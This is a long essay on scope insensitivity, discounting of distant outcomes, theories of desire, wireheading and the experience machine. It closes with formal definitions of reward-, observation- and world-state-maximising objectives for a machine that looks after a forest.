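Recent evidence has weakened the case for the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one identified victim than to statistical victims. Deborah Small and colleagues reported the effect in field experiments in 2007. Maier and colleagues repeated this work in 2024 and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications. They estimated that identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the differences in giving, with an upper limit of about 0.3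 per cent. Pooling 41 earlier results gives a correlation of only 0.05 between identification and help.

In another large replication, 1,835 American participants read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and chose how much of an imagined $5 to give towards a $500,000 treatment. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details had a detectable effect on the amount chosen. This counts against the idea that one child attracts more help than eight, but it is also a further case of scope insensitivity, because eight children attracted no more help than one.

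*Compassion fade* usually means a decline in help as the number of victims grows. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes it from levelling off, in which help quickly reaches a ceiling and stays there. Levelling off now looks like the safer description. A decline would need a further cause, such as people ignoring large groups of victims because their suffering is unpleasant to think about.

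### When people do respond to size

People's answers do sometimes reflect the size of the outcome. After the bird study, an expert panel advising the US government recommended that surveys of this kind pass a "scope test", in which separate groups are asked about different amounts of a good and should offer more money for the larger amount. The economist Richard Carson reviewed several dozen such tests in 1997 and found that most studies passed. Better questionnaires seem to have helped, since people answer more sensibly when they understand what the programme would do and believe it would work.

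Passing a scope test, however, shows only that the difference between responses is too large to be chance, not that it is proportional to the difference in size. If the offer for 200,000 birds had been $110 instead of $88, the study would have passed with a large enough sample, even though the exponent would have been only 0.07.

Direct comparison makes a larger difference. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, notes in a later foreword that each participant saw only one level of harm, whereas shoppers see the alternatives they are choosing between. He cites Foster and Mourato, who found that people were more sensitive to scope when they chose between options with different amounts of a good. When Fetherstonhaugh's students compared the three treatments side by side and could see how many people each would save, most ranked the one that saved the most lives first. Only about 16 per cent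 ranked the treatments by the proportion saved.

The way the numbers are presented can shape people's answers whether they see one number or two. A person who sees 2,000 next to 200,000 can easily tell what the experimenter is varying, so her answer may be arithmetic prompted by the layout. A person who sees 2,000 alone has nothing to compare it with, and few people know how many birds use a migration route or how many die each year in other ways. A number that a person cannot interpret will not affect her answer, however much she cares about birds.

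Feeling may also be a poor guide to quantity even when the number is clear. Hsee and Rottenstreich proposed that people value things either by calculation, which tracks amount, or by feeling, which mostly registers whether the thing is there. According to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, a 2021 replication confirmed one of their results, that monetary value affected people's responses to music books less than it affected their responses to cash. The effect explained only about 1 per cent of the variation, and FORRT classes the replication as mixed overall.

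### Rescaling and satiation

A neuron can fire only so fast, which gives the brain a problem with large numbers. If it reserved part of its range for every value it might ever meet, it would have little left for telling one apple from two. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa showed in 2009 how part of the monkey brain deals with this. He recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between amounts of juice. Many cells fired faster for better offers, but each extra unit of value added less firing when the session included a wider range of offers. Roughly,

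firing = F × (v − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

where v is the value of the offer and F is the most that value can add to the cell's firing. Suppose F is 40 spikes a second. If the offers run from 0 to 4 drops of juice, one drop adds 10 spikes. If they run from 0 to 10 drops, it adds 4.

If the worth of a good cause depends on a similar signal, the bird results are less strange. People who see just one of the numbers, 2,000 or 200,000, have to judge the cause against whatever else comes to mind, such as other charities they have heard of. Both groups may therefore value saving the birds about equally. When people see both numbers together, 2,000 falls at the bottom of the range and 200,000 at the top, which would explain why side-by-side comparison helps so much.

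Applying the juice results to birds is a guess, however. Rescaling alone also doesn't explain why people notice the difference between 10 and 1,000 deaths more than the difference between 1,000 and 100,000. The formula is linear, so within one range, twice the value above the lowest offer adds twice the firing. Something else must make the response grow more slowly at higher numbers.

The psychologist Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, suggests that concern grows more slowly as death tolls rise because people compare each disaster with those they have already heard of, and most disasters kill few people. Suppose someone remembers 100 disasters: 60 killed fewer than 10 people, 30 killed between 10 and 1,000, nine killed between 1,000 and 100,000, and one killed more. A new disaster with 10 deaths is worse than 60 of the 100, one with 1,000 deaths is worse than 90,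 and one with 100,000 is worse than 99. The first hundredfold increase in deaths raises the disaster's rank by 30 places, and the second raises it by only nine. Olivola's model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country like the UK, which rarely sees mass deaths, than in one that sees them often. It also predicts that people will have trouble feeling concern about the far future, because nobody remembers outcomes involving trillions of people to compare a new one with.

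Satiation also puts a ceiling on strength of preference. A thirsty person values the first glass of water highly but the tenth not at all, because the body no longer needs it. *Predictive regulation and human design* (Sterling, 2018) argues that evolution tuned human regulation for small satisfactions, since animals that matched intake to need wasted less energy. In this account, each pulse of dopamine lifts mood only briefly. Such a system does not need to register rewards a million times larger than a good meal.

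Economists allow for satiation in ordinary goods too. Defenders of Wildlife's *technical documentation of models* warns that a constant value per acre may be suitable for 10,000 acres of habitat but overstates what people would pay for a million. A simple curve with a ceiling is

offer = M × N/(N + h)

where M is the highest possible offer and h is the number of birds that brings half of it. With M at $88 and h at 200, the predicted offers for the three groups are $80, $87 and $88. The power law predicts $80, $84 and $88. The real averages were $80, $78 and $88, so neither is clearly better, and three noisy points could hardly decide between them. But the curves have different consequences for very large outcomes. Under the power law, concern continues to grow, extremely slowly. Under satiation it stops, and a person at the ceiling would not give another cent to save another billion birds.

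The desire that satiates may be for something other than the birds' survival. Suppose a shopper wants to feel that she has done something decent today. Offering $25 may satisfy this desire completely, so that saving more birds would add nothing for her. A desire for the birds to live has no such stopping point, because it remains partly unmet until every bird is saved.

It is sometimes correct to value each additional unit less. If a species needs 500,000 acres to survive, the next 500,000 matter less to someone who cares about the species. The same reasoning doesn't work for lives, because a person who drowns loses just as much whether one other person drowns or a million do.

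### Distance in time

Delay also weakens preferences, and psychologists have measured how fast. In a typical experiment, people or animals choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Their choices usually fit a hyperbola better than the exponential curve that economists prefer:

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Exponential discounting instead reduces a reward's value by the same fraction in every period, as γ does in the temporal-difference rule. The table compares discounting at k = 0.01 per day with exponential discounting at 3 per cent per year.

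| Delay | Share of value left, hyperbolic | Share of value left, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 97% |
| 100 years | 1/366 | 5% |
| 300 years | about 1/1,100 | about 1/7,100 |
| 1,000 years | about 1/3,650 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The hyperbolic discounter is far more impatient at first, but the curves cross at about 227 years, and she values benefits beyond that point more than the exponential discounter does. She also hardly distinguishes one remote date from another. Delaying a benefit from 1,000 to 1,100 years from now reduces its value by 9 per cent for her and by 95 per cent for the exponential discounter.

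Hyperbolic discounting also leads people to change their minds as payments get closer. With k at 0.01, $50 now is better than $60 in 30 days, which is worth about $46 today. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $50 is worth about $10.75 today and the $60 about $12.12, so the same person prefers to wait for the $60, but she will want the $50 when the year is up. In the same way, someone may sincerely favour a carbon tax that starts in ten years and oppose it when it is due.

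Taken literally, either curve implies almost no concern for the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one death today outweighs nearly seven trillion deaths in 1,000 years, far more people than have ever lived. Very few people would accept this, which suggests that the curve does not describe what they think about future deaths.

The discount rate k may not apply to other people's outcomes in the distant future. Experimenters estimate it from choices about the chooser's own money or juice, mostly over days or months, and a century is far outside that range. More importantly, people's reasons for wanting their own money early are mostly about themselves. A woman who would rather have $50 now might die first, need it for the rent, earn interest on it, or dislike waiting. None of these gives her a reason to care less about a child in 2300. The child is not waiting for anything,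 and the woman will not be there, so she cannot become impatient for the outcome to arrive.

Uncertainty does give her a reason to do less about remote outcomes, since the sea wall may have crumbled by 2300 or people may have moved inland. This makes her work less likely to help, but it doesn't make the people it would help less important. The uncertainty also need not grow by a fixed percentage every year, and the planning calculation for the sea wall already included it as a probability.

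### Concern for future generations

People's answers to direct questions about future lives depend heavily on the question. In a 1994 survey, Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives now and others that would save more lives later. The typical respondent valued one life saved today as much as about 45 lives saved 100 years from now. This implies a discount rate of nearly 4 per cent a year, not far from the rates economists use for money.

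Shane Frederick challenged this in 2003 by wording the question in several ways. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most judged them equally bad. Other wordings produced steep discounting, as Cropper's had. When people choose between programmes, they may think about practical matters, for example that later generations will find a cure or that the later programme may never happen. Comparing two deaths mostly avoids such thoughts. If that explains the difference, Cropper's respondents may have doubted the future programmes without valuing future people less.

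More recent work does find a decline in concern itself. Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues ran four studies with 823 participants in total for *Moral Future-Thinking* (2024). Participants reported feeling less morally obligated to people further in the future, less concerned about them and less willing to help them. The decline was smaller among participants who imagined the future more vividly and those who already agreed that the long-term future matters morally. The vividness result fits Hume's view that misery moves us when we picture it clearly. But it is a correlation, and people who care about the future may spend more time imagining it.

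In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge human extinction. They asked people to consider three futures: one with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of humanity and one in which it kills everyone. Nearly everyone could rank these. They then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent, or between 80 and 100 per cent. Anyone who counts future generations has a strong reason to choose the second difference, since only extinction prevents all of them from existing. Fewer than a quarter of those who read the plain version of the question chose it. When the question described a very long and very good future for the survivors, the share rose to about three quarters.

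Many people, then, have no settled objection to counting the unborn. They leave them out until somebody mentions them, much as a planner's total for a city leaves out whatever her world-model doesn't contain. But none of the people who gave these answers had to pay anything, and people tend to overstate what they would pay even for present goods. In his foreword to the bird study, Boyle cites a review of 28 comparisons between hypothetical and real payments, in which the median overstatement was 35 per cent.

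### Multiply or divide

Some people who know about scope insensitivity try to correct for it by counting. Yudkowsky's slogan for this is "shut up and multiply". In *Circular Altruism* (2008), he considers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and saving 500 lives with a probability of 90 per cent. He thinks that someone who cares about the people rather than her own comfort with the decision should choose the second option, because it saves 450 lives on average (0.9 × 500), even though the first feels safer and many people would take it. By the same reasoning, if one life deserves a great effort, a million lives deserve a million times as much, even though nobody can feel a million times as strongly about them.

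Someone who feels strongly about one stranger and only slightly more strongly about a million has two inconsistent reactions. She can keep her reaction to the one and multiply it by a million. In 2010, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why she should not instead keep her reaction to the million and divide it by a million, concluding that she ought to care very little about the one.

The two corrections give very different prices in the bird study. If $80 is the right price for 2,000 birds, each bird is worth 4 cents, and 200,000 birds are worth $8,000. If $88 is the right price for 200,000 birds, each bird is worth 0.044 cents, and 2,000 birds are worth 88 cents. Both pairs of prices are proportional to the number of birds, so consistency alone doesn't determine which pair is right.

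In experiments, people seem more inclined to resolve this inconsistency by caring less about the individual than by caring more about the many. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), some potential donors learned that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. These donors gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. The 2024 replication did not find greater giving to identified victims, so this result needs confirming before anyone relies on it. Still, it suggests that campaigners who point out the inconsistency to make people more generous may reduce giving instead.

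The case for multiplying concern for one victim by the number of victims is that we have a good explanation of why the feeling stops growing that doesn't depend on the victims' worth. If neurons rescale their responses, remembered disasters are mostly small, and the wish to help satiates, then a person's reaction to a million deaths would be about as weak as it is even if each death mattered enormously. Her reaction to one person in front of her has fewer such limits. Most people also don't think their concern for a friend is exaggerated and should be corrected by remembering how many other people there are.

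But the reaction to one person has causes too. Sympathy probably evolved to serve relatives and allies, and a stranger's face may trigger it much as saccharin triggers the response to sugar. Someone who discounts one reaction because of its causes should examine the other in the same way. Multiplication also magnifies any error in the starting value. If a shopper writes down $80 because it seems a decent amount to give to charity, multiplying it by 100 gives $8,000, which is no better a measure of the birds' value.

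In *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013) do not expect people's feelings to match the scale of a genocide, so they recommend laws and institutions that commit governments to act on a reasoned view of their obligations, regardless of how people feel. This seems more practical than asking each citizen to multiply the value of one life by the number at risk, though whoever writes the rules still has to decide how much one life should count.

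A person who reaches a judgement by multiplying may desire what it favours, or may only believe she ought to desire it. The side-by-side experiments support part of Yudkowsky's claim, since most people who see the numbers together want to save more lives rather than fewer. They would presumably also agree that 200,000 birds matter more than 2,000, but that ranking doesn't settle whether the 2,000 are worth $80 or 88 cents.

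## Whether these attitudes are preferences about outcomes

Someone who judges that 200,000 birds matter more than 2,000 may or may not have a stronger desire to save the larger number, depending on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that. Their theories also have different implications for outcomes that a person will never see. Suppose a woman of 80 says she wants the old forest near her village to be standing in 200 years. She will die long before then and never find out whether it is.

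### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the motivational theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, complain that philosophers often assume this theory and rarely defend it in detail. Under the theory, the old woman wants the forest to survive if she would do whatever she believed would protect it, such as signing a covenant against logging or leaving money to a trust, even if she never learned the result. The theory also distinguishes her from someone who wants only to feel that the forest is safe, since that person would be just as willing to pay for convincing fake evidence that it is.

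However, the theory seems to imply that people have desires they lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault. The belief makes her nervous, so she serves that way, though she doesn't want to double-fault. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees. He doesn't enjoy it or want to hear anything, and he can give no reason for it. It seems odd to say that he wants the radios to be on.

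The theory also seems to miss some desires, because people can want things that no action could bring about. A person might wish she had never been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Galen Strawson illustrated this objection with the Weather Watchers, an imaginary race of intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts and emotions but cannot behave in any way and are not disposed to. Strawson thinks they can still want the sun to shine. Humans similarly cannot affect some large-scale outcomes, such as whether there is happy life in a galaxy that no signal from Earth could reach.

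A defender of the motivational theory can call these attitudes wishes instead of desires, or say that people who have them are disposed to act but lack the opportunity. Someone who cares about the distant galaxy would press a button to help it if she came to believe that the button worked. The second reply doesn't apply to the Weather Watchers, because Strawson stipulates that they have no disposition to act. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, adds that if they came to believe in prayer, their feelings about sunshine would give them a reason to pray, even if they couldn't act on it.

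The example shows that desire without any disposition to act is conceivable, but what this implies about humans is less clear. If a man said he cared about the distant galaxy but would not press a button to help it, even with nothing to lose, most of us would doubt that he cared.

Even if desires normally lead to action, their effect on action may be a poor measure of their strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parent may be more ready to act for a child's welfare when the parent is wide awake, or when the benefit comes now instead of in a month, but presumably wants the child's welfare just as much in other cases. If so, experiments that infer discount rates from choices may overstate how much less people care about remote outcomes.

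### Desire as reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder instead identify desires with states of the reward system. On their theory, a person desires something for its own sake if her reward system treats it as a reward, meaning that representations of it drive the kind of learning that juice drove in the monkeys. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) repeats their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he wants the smile, or more likely the approval it signifies. He still has this desire when he is asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organised.

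Representations drive learning in the brain, so the old woman can want the forest to survive after her death even though its survival then cannot reward her. If the theory required the outcome itself to occur in her lifetime, nobody could want anything to happen after their own death. If she heard that the council had banned logging for ever, she would represent the forest as surviving, and if this representation would produce a learning signal, Arpaly and Schroeder can say that she wants the forest to survive. She doesn't need to hear any such news, since the theory depends only on how her reward system would respond to it.

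A forged announcement would produce the same learning signal, but that doesn't show that she only wants good news. The forgery would also produce the same belief, and nobody would conclude that her belief is about the announcement. According to Schroeder, desires get their contents from the same representational capacities as beliefs. If she can believe something about the forest in 200 years, she can also want something about it. It is still uncertain whether the learning signal comes from the idea of the surviving forest or from the idea that she helped to save it.

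Pober thinks the theory gets ordinary cases wrong. In one example, Marge finds the idea of frog legs disgusting, but she tries some to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. In another, Homer buys a kind of chocolate bar he adored as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. The frog legs rewarded Marge and the chocolate did not reward Homer, so the original theory implies that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted the chocolate since he was a child. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken, and hadn't known that frog legs do. Pober's objection about timing seems harder to answer, because desires have to move people before they get what they want, and the brain registers a received reward only afterwards.

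He therefore holds that to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding. The reward system computes this expectation, which may differ from what the person consciously believes. More exactly, a monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to cues, such as the light, that it has learned to associate with juice.

The point about timing applies even more strongly to the forest, because no reward for its survival ever arrives, so whatever moves the old woman must operate in advance. But Pober's definition doesn't fit her well, because it requires the thing desired to be directly rewarding, as drinking juice is, and the brain to have linked it with cues. No cue in her experience has ever come before a forest 200 years from now. He also says the reward system predicts only the very near future. Taken literally, his definition implies that she may want to walk in the forest this afternoon,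 or to hear that it is safe, but that she cannot want it to outlast her.

A looser definition would help, because Pober's leaves out two ways the idea of a surviving forest could have gained its value. The idea could have become desirable for its own sake, as Pober mentions cues can for people, and as seems to happen when rats press a lever for a cue linked to sugar they no longer like. Its value could also come from a planner's calculation like the one about the sea wall.

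Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), also gives a more general reason to be cautious about tying desire so closely to current neuroscience. In it, he counted the desire for food as merely a means to keeping blood sugar and similar variables near their targets. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought this was a stretch in the case of a hungry child reaching for a bread roll. By Schroeder's reasoning, the old woman might want the forest for its own sake and her lunch only as a means, since her concern for the forest doesn't vary with her appetite.

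### Desire as pleasure in a thought

Smithies holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it, or displeasure when imagining its absence. Strawson had suggested that people with a desire are disposed to feel pleased when they believe it has come true. Smithies revises this because of cases like that of Charlotte, who wants to watch an unusual sport again but would lose interest as soon as she knew whether she would get the chance. She would never be pleased to learn that she would get the chance, but she enjoys the thought of watching.

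This theory easily accounts for the old woman's attitude. She can picture the forest standing without her and feel pleased at the thought, even though she will never learn what happens to it and may be too frail to protect it.

Someone might object that on this theory she merely likes daydreaming about trees. Smithies responds by distinguishing pleasure in the content of a thought from pleasure in the act of thinking it. A fan of horror films may enjoy imagining gruesome scenes without desiring them, since he would hate to see them in reality. This is the right distinction for large-scale outcomes, but in practice a person would have to apply it by introspection, which may give her too favorable a view of her own desires.

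Smithies ties the strength of a desire to how much pleasure someone is disposed to feel in imagining its object. On this theory, a person who enjoys picturing 200,000 rescued birds no more than picturing 2,000 wants both outcomes equally. If she offers the same amount of money to save either number, her scope insensitivity accurately reflects her desires. Multiplying the value of one bird by the number of birds would change only her opinion about what she ought to do.

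Smithies accepts that people can act on such opinions, and gives the example of a man who does his duty but takes no pleasure in it or even in the thought of it. This man must desire to do his duty if the motivational theory is right, but Smithies thinks he may have no such desire and may simply believe that doing his duty is right. A donor who gives more when there are more birds, without feeling any differently about them, could be similar.

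### Whether people want only the feeling

If pleasure plays such a large part in desire, people who say they care about the distant future may really want only the pleasure. The science of affect, which studies pleasant and unpleasant feelings, can seem to support this. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers draws on his 2024 book *Human Motives* to describe how people decide. When someone imagines an option, valuation networks in her brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how she represents the option, so the option itself seems attractive or repellent. Because Carruthers thinks this happens in nearly every decision, his account may appear to support psychological hedonism, the claim that everyone always aims at their own pleasure.

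The inference confuses taking pleasure in the thought of an outcome with expecting pleasure from it. The thought of the forest surviving pleases the old woman before she signs the covenant, so she doesn't need to sign it to get that pleasure. The pleasure explains why the covenant appeals to her, but her goal is the forest's survival. The Notre Dame critic credits the philosopher Moritz Schlick with a theory of this kind, in which present pleasure in the thought of an outcome explains both selfish and unselfish actions.

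Carruthers argues that pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly how much something would help the organism survive and reproduce, and he doesn't describe pleasure as the goal either. A person who feels pleasure doesn't think of it in terms of adaptive value. On this view, a desire can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can.

This seems to imply, strangely, that an 80-year-old woman's pleasure in the thought of a forest standing in 200 years is a mistake, like the pleasure of saccharin, because the forest will do nothing for her survival or reproduction. But even if it is a mistake in this sense, her desire is still about the forest, just as a person who overestimates a painting is still thinking about the painting. Few people would give up their concern for the year 2300 because it does not help them reproduce.

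### Wireheading

Another way to test whether people want only the feeling is to offer it without the outcome. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever that sent an electric current into their brains. In later experiments some rats pressed it thousands of times an hour. Humans can also stimulate their reward systems directly, which is called wireheading. Almost no healthy people ask surgeons for electrodes, though we would expect them to if reward were all they wanted.

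This is weaker evidence than it looks. Brain surgery is dangerous, and few people have any idea what the current would feel like. It might not be pleasant, since rats with electrodes that raised their dopamine ate more without seeming to enjoy the food more. Many people do take drugs that act on the reward system, and some give up everything else they care about for them.

People's desires before they try the drug are more revealing. A mother may refuse heroin because she knows that she would come to want it more than she wants to look after her children. If she cared only about future reward, this would be a reason to take it. She is judging that possible future by her current desires, which are about her children. We would expect her reluctance on Byrnes's account of credit assignment, because she learned to value people and things long before she knew anything about reward signals. A rat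 cannot refuse in this way, because it learns what the lever does only by pressing it.

The reward theories disagree about how much someone who is already addicted wants the drug. Drugs of abuse make the brain overestimate how much reward the next dose will bring. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, this drives the addict's behaviour out of proportion to his desire for the drug, and so reduces his blame for taking it. For Pober, the inflated prediction is the desire, so the addict does want the drug that much. The same question would arise about a man who could not stop pressing a button wired to his brain.

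### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that we care about more than our experiences. He seems to have been right that most people would refuse. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) cites a survey by Dan Weijers in which only 16 per cent of 79 people said they would plug in.

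People may refuse for other reasons, however. They may doubt that the machine would work, feel responsible for their families, or simply prefer the life they have. To test the last possibility, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story. He asked 72 American students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports how their answers depended on what they learned about their real lives:

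| Description of real life | Share who chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are biased towards the status quo, so their answers to Nozick's experience machine thought experiment are not evidence that they value contact with reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also points to the meaning people find in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

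The groups were so small that, if they were equal in size, the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. As Rowland points out, the reversed story still has a bias, which now favours the machine because the machine is the status quo. Even so, about half the students in two of the groups wanted to leave. Those who stayed may have been reluctant to abandon the friends and relatives they thought they had, which would be a bias in favour of the familiar only if caring about particular people is a bias.

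Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. Boris has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent thought he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. But Rowland pointed out that these people might value reality and still think a much more enjoyable life outweighs it. He gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

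Rowland's result is hard to reconcile with the view that people care only about how life feels. On that view the choice should not matter, but only one of the 73 people said it made no difference. The result doesn't show that people value reality very highly, since they would choose the same way if reality mattered to them only as a tie-breaker. Weijers's result suggests that many people would give up reality for enough extra pleasure.

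Boris's case also bears only indirectly on large-scale outcomes. People were asked what would be best for Boris and told to ignore the effects on his family and on society. Someone could think the machine would be best for him and still hope he votes for the sea wall before entering it.

A closer test would be to offer the old woman a choice between the covenant and a pill that would convince her, falsely, that the forest has permanent protection. She would feel better after taking the pill, because with the covenant she would still worry about loggers and fires. If she wanted only the feeling, she would take the pill. Most people who leave money to conservation trusts would probably refuse the pill, though their survey answers would be as hypothetical as the answers about Boris.

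### Preferences that resemble beliefs

Some people feel almost nothing when they think about the year 1,000,000 but still believe that the people living then matter as much as anyone alive today. Their preference seems closer to a belief about what is better than to a craving, and it also responds to evidence as a belief does. If the old woman learned that her forest was killing off a rarer one downstream, she might immediately stop wanting hers to survive, without any new experience of forests.

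On the simplest version of this view, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she is confident that it is good. David Lewis showed in 1988 that this conflicts with standard decision theory. Suppose the old woman is 80 per cent confident that the forest's survival would be good, thinks the forest has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and treats the two questions as independent. If a good outcome counts as 1 and any other as 0, she values the forest's survival at 0.8, which matches her confidence.

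Now a reliable informant tells her that at least one of two things is true: the forest will survive, or its survival would be good. She had given a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to both being false, and she can now rule that out. Her confidence that survival would be good rises to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. But the informant's statement is true in every case where the forest survives, so she learns nothing new about those cases. Decision theory calculates the value of the forest's survival from those cases alone, so that value stays at 0.8 and no longer matches her belief.

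Huw Price suggested one of several repairs, in which the strength of her desire should match her confidence that survival is good if the forest survives, which stays at 0.8. So Lewis's argument refutes one formula but doesn't show that desires can't depend on beliefs about value. A simpler objection is that rats want to get away from cats, though they presumably have no concept of goodness. So some desires are not beliefs about what is good, but a person's views about the far future could still be such beliefs even if her hunger is not.

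A belief about what is better also has to lead to action. The rats that lost their dopamine neurons stopped seeking food, though they still liked it, and a human with the same damage would probably not get up to sign a covenant, however convinced she was of its importance. Every preference that leads to action may therefore depend on the reward system. But the dopamine system could be necessary for acting on a moral judgement without being the source of that judgement.

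Carruthers's account suggests a closer dependence, because a judgement would normally influence a decision only if the thought of the outcome also produced some pleasure or displeasure. Someone who was convinced that extinction would be terrible but felt nothing about it might say so in a survey and then do nothing. Smithies's dutiful man is meant to be a counterexample, but he is imaginary, and a real person like him might feel something. The dispute may matter less in practice. In the experiment with unfamiliar pictures, arbitrary goals produced reward-like signals within minutes, so people who accept a goal because of an argument may soon find progress towards it rewarding.

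### Values in the way a mind divides up the future

Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a mind's values are not located only in reward. In reinforcement learning, the theory behind the temporal-difference rule, a reward is a number received at a certain time. Before a learner can work out which actions lead to reward, something has to divide the world into a manageable set of situations and options, called a state space. Someone planning tomorrow could ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay at home or go out. Which question she asks can change how she spends the day, even if her tastes are the same.

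Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about the rule that separates meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that part of her still values her former way of life.

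Aronowitz accepts that the division merely reflects what a mind finds rewarding in the case of a simple robot built to escape from mazes, because its designer can work out the best way to divide up the maze from the reward and the computation required. She denies this for humans, whose divisions also come from their language, culture and past. In one study, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. It is implausible that the two groups marked events differently because of what they found rewarding at the time.

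Her argument could help explain how people come to have preferences about large-scale outcomes. Someone who divides the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" puts the death of 80 per cent of humanity in the same category as extinction, and cannot prefer one to the other until she distinguishes them. This may partly explain why Schubert and colleagues got such different answers once they described the survivors' long future. If so, an argument like MacAskill's could change what people work towards without changing what they find rewarding.

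It is less clear that a division amounts to caring about something. If Masha would happily eat a cheeseburger, it seems more natural to say that she has kept a habit than that she still half-values the rule. A division also can't select an option by itself. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza always chooses the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes and forgets about coatings, which make more difference to birds. His categories determine which windows he compares, but he picks one over another because he values birds. Aronowitz agrees that reward remains an important part of valuing. So her account gives culture and reasoning more influence over what people prefer, but it doesn't explain how a belief about the far future could motivate them without reward.

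### The stranger on the train

Even if the old woman has a preference about the forest, it may seem odd to say that she benefits from its survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. He comes to want strongly that she succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. Suppose she succeeds years later and he never hears about it. He got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that this made his own life better. Parfit used a similar case, about a stranger who recovers from an illness, to reject the theory that people benefit whenever the world turns out as they want.

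The same distinction applies to the forest. If it is still standing in 200 years, the world will be as the old woman wanted it to be. She can want this whether or not it would benefit her so long after her death. Parfit likewise wants the stranger to succeed, though he gains nothing from it. Some people seem to overlook this when they argue that, because a dead woman gains nothing from a forest, she must have wanted only a feeling she could enjoy while she was alive.

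Parfit also considered a narrower theory, on which people benefit only when their desires about their own lives are fulfilled. If the old woman had spent 30 years replanting the forest, its survival might make her life more successful, whereas the stranger's career could not make Parfit's life more successful. But a neighbour who had not helped replant the forest could want it to survive just as much as she did.

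Smithies describes the opposite case, in which a creature benefits without having a preference. Some simple animals may feel pleasure and displeasure but be unable to imagine that things could be otherwise. On his theory these animals have no desires, but a warm place in the sun is still good for them.

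## How a non-human optimiser's objective can refer to the world

The theories of desire that apply to the old woman and her forest describe creatures that act from motives, feel pleasure or learn from rewards. An optimiser may feel nothing, and its objective may be a single line of code. That objective can still be about the forest and not just signals from it. Whether it is depends on what goes into the optimiser's score.

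### Three kinds of objective

Suppose engineers build a machine to look after the forest. It has a camera and can call out fire crews. In the formulas below, h is the history of everything the machine has observed and done, a is an action it might take next, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

A *reward maximiser* receives a number r at every step, perhaps from a forester who presses a button when the trees look healthy. It chooses the action with the highest expected total over the next m steps:

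score(a) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ | h, a]

An *observation maximiser* has no reward signal. Its designers write a function u that scores what it observes, for example by giving a point for a camera picture full of trees:

score(a) = E[u(o₁, o₂, …, oₘ) | h, a]

A *world-state maximiser* scores states of the world, and uses its observations only as evidence about which state is the real one:

score(a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × u(s)

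The sum covers every state s that the machine's world-model allows, and a state can include times and places that no camera will record. The planner made this same calculation about the sea wall. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly describes human values as a value for each outcome a person cares about, where an outcome is a set of fully specified possible worlds. The outcome "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" includes every possible world in which that is true, however else those worlds differ.

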